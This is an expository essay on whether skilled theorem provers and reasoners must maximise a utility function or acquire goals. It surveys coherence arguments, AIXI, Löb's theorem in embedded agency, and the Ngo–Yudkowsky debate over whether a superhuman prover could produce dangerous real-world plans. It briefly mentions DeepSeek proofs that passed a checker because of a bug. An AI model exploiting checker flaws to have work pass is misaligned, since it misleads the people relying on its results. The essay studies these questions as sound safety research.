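Many arguments that intelligent agents must maximise something start from coherence, which means making choices that follow certain rules of consistency. If an agent breaks these rules, some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. An agent that obeys them behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a number assigned to each outcome. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) argues that this conclusion has almost no content.

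Shah, a researcher in AI safety, uses a construction that others had found before him. Let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns 1 at every step, and nobody can earn more, so its behaviour maximises U perfectly.

For the prover that wrote the three-line proof that 12 is even, h is the list of lines so far and a is the next line. The prover scores 1 for each line, or 3 in total. If its third line had been "12 is divisible by 4 or the moon is made of cheese", it would have scored only 2. But a prover that always writes that line scores the full 3 under the function built from its own behaviour. So do a prover that infers x = 6 from 3x = 15 and a program that prints random characters.

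Shah explains that expected utility theory still has content for someone who has beliefs about what might happen and preferences over limited outcomes, such as amounts of money. But when the outcomes are complete histories and each choice leads to exactly one of them, the consistency rules only require a ranking, and an observer can always rank what actually happened first.

A description has content if it rules something out. Suppose a prover makes 20 choices, each among 10 permitted steps, so that 10²⁰ different runs are possible. "It maximises some utility function" is compatible with all of them. "It takes the clause with the fewest parts, and the older one in a tie" is compatible with only one run on any given problem, so a single wrong pick refutes it. But this second description only states a rule. To justify talk of optimisation, a description should also let us predict what the prover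 will do when circumstances change. If someone adds a lemma that would halve the length of a proof, a prover that minimises length will start to use it, while one that repeats a fixed sequence of steps won't. A utility function built from the prover's past steps doesn't let us predict which will happen.

Some claims about provers meet this standard. For example, one can predict from AlphaProof's reward that its training will favour splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty, and an experiment could show this prediction to be false.

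### Why AIXI has no use for proofs

Some theories specify an objective in advance but still leave out deduction. The best known is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts with a probability for every computable environment it might be in, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments.

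*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Demski and Garrabrant, illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his mind and already knows which button presses lead to which results in each. He is uncertain only about empirical facts, not logical ones.

Suppose the game rewards a valid proof of a certain theorem, no longer than 80 symbols. Once AIXI has learned the rules, it compares the results of every possible string and submits one that earns the reward. This is the British Museum algorithm with unlimited computation, so AIXI doesn't need a lemma, an estimate of how much work remains or a reason to try one approach before another.

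AIXI does seem to deduce, since working out what a program will print means deriving consequences from its code. But the definition treats all these consequences as already available, so the theory only covers which action to take once the reasoning is finished. Assuming unlimited computation removes everything that makes deduction difficult for a mathematician. AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can finish that reasoning. The theory can therefore be right about ideal agents without explaining why any actual agent should prove anything.

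### A reasoner smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy must be smaller than that world, so she can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She can't use Bayesian reasoning in its usual form, which starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules some of them out. She will be unsure about the consequences of things she already knows, so logical uncertainty returns and she has to decide what to think about.

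Emmy can also reason about herself, and this kind of deduction can interfere with optimisation. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take either a $5 or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount, that taking the $10 leads to another, and that the first amount is larger. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

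Such a proof may exist, although it seems obvious that none does. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this implication about itself.

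By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent can therefore prove P, and it takes the $5 if given enough time.

Every inference here is valid, and the agent is right that 5 is more than 0. But to apply its objective function, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, and a true "if" statement about something that won't happen doesn't provide this. Supposing that 91 is prime raises the same difficulty, though here the agent's payoff depends on the answer.

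Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. An agent that tries short proofs first, and takes whichever note its proof favours, will take the $10, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 leads to $10. But in an equivalent world that is harder to predict, the misleading proof becomes the shortest. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour doesn't reliably help. An agent that is confident of turning left might think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then avoid turning right because damaged agents come to harm. A more promising repair is to make the agent try every action occasionally, so that it can learn what each one leads to if it plays similar games often enough.

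### Whether a reward learner would come to use logic

If repeated experience can correct bad reasoning, perhaps a theory of intelligence only needs to describe learning from reward, and a learner will develop logic if it is useful. In 2019 Demski asked whether a sufficiently capable learner would come to use logic. He was arguing with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents.

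Demski began with prediction. An agent that wants reward could learn from reward alone, keeping the strategies that earn more without predicting anything. But prediction seems to be an important part of intelligence, because an agent can learn a lot about the world by watching before it acts. Predicting is a different task from getting reward, but it offers plentiful feedback, and being good at it helps the agent get reward. Demski suggested that logic is another such task. An agent could make up mathematical puzzles, check its answers and so improve the reasoning it will later use to get reward.

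His example was chess. Once someone understands the rules, their progress should be limited by how long they spend thinking, not by how many games they have played, because they can work through many imagined games before the first real one.

Kosoy preferred to start with what an agent should achieve rather than how it works inside. Her usual criterion is a limit on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with following the best strategy from the start. The criterion doesn't mention prediction, but the algorithms she uses to meet it build models of the world, so she could give a reason why prediction helps. She wasn't convinced that anyone could do the same for logic.

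Kosoy proposed using repetition for problems in which agents can read each other's programs. Learning agents from a population would meet in pairs, see each other's source code, play a single game and then move on to new partners. They could learn from the results how to reason about source code, without trying to prove theorems about it.

She also sketched a design called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run any program on a computer for a limited time and decides which ones are worth running. The agent can hypothesise that some part of the world behaves like a certain program. Suppose, for example, that it earns a reward for quickly saying whether a 30-digit number is prime. After a few examples, it might guess that the right answer is always the one that trial division gives. Trial division is a very short program, but it may need about 10¹⁵ divisions for a 30-digit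 number, so the answer comes too late. A much faster test exists, but its program is longer, and the agent would need far more examples to find it from rewards alone. In its free time, however, the agent can run both programs on smaller numbers, learn that they agree, and then use the fast one.

Kosoy called the idea half-baked and hadn't worked out the details, but it gives a reward learner a reason to think about mathematics before it needs the answer, which is much of what Demski wanted. The agent becomes confident that the two programs agree by trying them rather than by proving it, so it learns a mathematical fact by induction.

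Demski and Kosoy disagreed about whether this leaves anything out. Demski didn't want to limit the agent's puzzles to calculations that are sure to finish, because any such limit might exclude something worth learning from. Kosoy replied that the agent will never run a program for more than a short time, and she doubted that proving theorems about longer runs would lead to a workable theory that was better than a simpler one. They also disagreed about training. Demski accepted that an agent needs experience to learn the rules of chess, but he thought a designer who also supplies a long series of similar games has done part of the agent's thinking for it. He thought the agent should work out for itself which imagined cases resemble the one it faces. Kosoy thought that questions may not make sense without a series of problems in the background.

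Kosoy's later programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), includes an idea called infra-Bayesian logic, so she didn't exclude logic for good.

If Kosoy was right in 2019, a theory of reward can cover deduction without mentioning it, as one of many habits that lower regret. But an agent can learn from reward only if it can observe the reward. *Learning and logic* gives the example of finding the mass of the Higgs boson, where the learner has no external way to check whether it has succeeded. Proof checkers provide such a check for finished proofs, which is why learned provers have done so well. A mathematician has no comparable way to check whether a credence of 0.7 in an unproved conjecture is a good one. Demski said logical induction helped him understand conjecture, though he granted that it is far too slow to be how people do it.

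### Whether skill at mathematics brings goals

If proving theorems well requires the same machinery as pursuing goals in the world, a very good prover might have such goals. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in September 2021, in online conversations moderated by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought a system trained only to prove the theorems it is given could far exceed human ability without having any goals about the world. Mathematics seemed to him to involve much more pattern recognition than running a company, which takes long-term memory, motivation and consistent effort over years. He cited GPT-3, then a leading language model, as a system that could do some reasoning while hardly pursuing any goals.

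Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know how a skill works tend to imagine it as more separate from other skills than it is. He compared hoping for a harmless prover to hoping for a car that can drive only if it is painted red. Training on red cars also produces the ability to drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wants it. People prove theorems with abilities that evolved for making handaxes and dealing with other people, so he expected skill at proving theorems to carry over to other tasks too.

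A commenter pointed out a weakness in the handaxe argument. Evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems, so any animal that proves them must be reusing abilities it has for other reasons. We would see this reuse in people whether or not theorem proving requires it. A machine trained on proofs from the start would not need to reuse abilities developed for other purposes.

Yudkowsky also said that "Human math is very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Proof search does involve goals, and some programs work backwards from them, but these goals are statements in a formal language, which the programs reach by writing symbols. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted the difference. He thought it plausibly much easier to build a prover that is superhuman at formal proofs but isn't an agent, and said that his model of intelligence didn't rule it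 out. Such a prover might combine a network that has memorised a great many shallow patterns with an outer search like AlphaZero's. He was more worried about science, where a system has to form hypotheses about the real world, plan experiments and explain its results to people.

Ngo then asked about a system that writes plans but never carries them out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in the planning. If someone describes the actual world to the planner instead of an imaginary one, it produces plans that would work in the actual world, even though nothing inside the planner has changed.

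This argument can apply to a prover. Suppose someone describes the world as a list of axioms and asks the prover for a proof that some series of actions leads to a certain result. A proof that constructs the series is a plan. The prover is unchanged and still has no preference among theorems, but its output could now be dangerous.

In a later exchange with readers, Soares gave a reason why this is harder than it sounds. One reader hoped a theorem prover could help make AI safe by proving that a suitable optimiser exists. Soares pictured an optimiser as a function that takes a description of which actions lead to which outcomes and returns an action. A perfect one certainly exists, because "return the best action" defines it, but proving this doesn't help. The hard part is producing the description. Nobody knows the exact laws of physics, a useful description has to be much coarser than those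 laws anyway, and someone still has to calculate the consequences of each action and judge how good they are. Soares thought that by the time people could write down the kind of theorem the reader wanted, they would already have done most of the work.

He meant this as a warning against relying on provers for safety. It also weakens the case for fearing them, because a system that only proves the statements people give it also lacks that description and can't plan without it.

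Shah's reply to the general argument is that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals. He imagines an agent that could predict the future accurately and knows how to change it, but whose actions don't depend on its predictions. He says nobody would build such an agent, so the question becomes what people do build. Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a set of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Together they could exceed human ability without being a single agent with long-term aims. A prover that takes a statement and returns a proof, or gives up after three days, fits this picture.

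Neither reply settles Yudkowsky's claim about red and blue cars, which concerns what training is likely to produce. A system with a limited task can still have learned more general abilities than the task requires.

### Valid steps and consistent choices

Yudkowsky has drawn a closer parallel between proofs and goals. In *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*, he calls a proof step locally valid if steps of that kind produce only true statements from true statements. *Validity*, a wiki entry he edited in May 2026, gives the example of adding 2 to both sides of an equation. Dividing both sides by x isn't valid, because x might be 0, and dividing both sides of 0 × 1 = 0 × 2 by 0 would give 1 = 2. One can check validity a step at a time, without knowing what the argument will conclude.

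Choices can also be consistent locally. Suppose someone trades five apples for two oranges, then trades the oranges for four apples. They have lost an apple and gained nothing. Yudkowsky argued that training which penalises such losses will make each small decision consistent with the others, until the whole system roughly resembles something that maximises a utility. He compared this to the photons in a laser, which all travel in the same direction. A reader who defended him added that this consistency is probably a general skill, since plans for different tasks have a lot in common and nearly every task rewards consistency.

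The parallel between valid steps and consistent choices is instructive, but they guarantee different things. Valid steps guarantee a true conclusion if the premises are true, and that truth doesn't depend on the reasoner, whereas consistent choices guarantee only that the reasoner doesn't work against itself. A prover can also have either property without the other. The British Museum algorithm takes only valid steps but wastes nearly all its effort, while a prover with an invalid inference rule could still divide its time sensibly among lemmas.

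The pressure Yudkowsky describes therefore acts on the prover's choice of steps, not on its inferences. A prover with limited computing time does better if it doesn't abandon a promising lemma for a worse one and then spend time returning to it. Training for success within a time limit should make its use of time more consistent, and it could fairly be said to pursue proofs efficiently. But the utility this consistency suggests concerns proofs and computing time. Concluding that the prover will also care about anything outside mathematics requires the separate claim that its skills and aims will spread.

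### Evidence from the provers of 2026

Parts of this dispute are now easier to judge. AlphaProof has the structure that Yudkowsky described in 2021, and other provers have since solved every problem in a Putnam competition. This confirms that training on formal proofs can produce great skill at them. It doesn't yet confirm that such a narrow system can be superhuman, because people solve competition problems too.

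If most of OpenAI's manuscripts are correct, a machine has proved hundreds of things that no person had proved, and the ability Ngo imagined exists. But the manuscripts contain arguments written for people to read, and Yudkowsky's concession was about a system that outputs machine-readable proofs and doesn't need to explain them. He also allowed that a shallow system with enough memory and search might prove a single famous conjecture. Until outsiders can use OpenAI's model, they can't check whether it works like that or has a deeper grasp of mathematics.

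None of these results is evidence about whether the systems have goals about the world. A system that wanted only to finish the proof could write the same lemma as one that wanted to impress its makers. The DeepSeek proofs that passed because of a bug don't resolve the question either, since they may reflect only a bad habit. Evidence about goals would have to come from what a system does when it has no theorem to prove, or from examining its internal workings.

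### Goals as models

Ngo has since questioned whether a utility function is the right way to describe a goal. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes that a goal is more like a model of the world, except that it represents how an agent wants things to be. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they give a number to every possible state of the world, usually from a few simple features. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect with a cathedral in mind knows in detail how its parts should fit together, but may have no idea how to score two cathedrals that both fall short.

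Ngo connects this to Demski's distinction between selection and control. Like Demski's missile, an agent with a goal-model corrects its course without scoring every way it could fail. Ngo thinks this describes an agent best when it is already close to its goal. A student who hopes to run a large company one day is still far from that goal, and first has to choose between plans.

For deduction, the proposal replaces the question of what a reasoner maximises with that of what it is steering towards. This fits a mathematician who is filling the gaps in an outline of a proof. She doesn't need to rank all the proofs she might have written, and she can tell that a lemma doesn't fit even if she can't quantify the mismatch. The proposal fits much less well at the start, when she has no outline and must choose between approaches. The limits on measuring distance from a proof also remain, because an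 outline can look nearly complete when the missing lemma is false.

One commenter on Ngo's post described a kind of game-playing program that already works without a utility function. Its designers train it to predict the moves in recorded games, then specify that the player will win and have it play the moves it predicts. It plays reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win, because it is predicting what a winner would do. A language model that writes a whole proof in one attempt may work in much the same way, producing what usually follows "Here is a correct proof".

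Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is. Until someone defines goal-models more precisely, they are open to Shah's objection too, because one could say of any prover that its goal-model is a picture of itself writing exactly the lines it writes.
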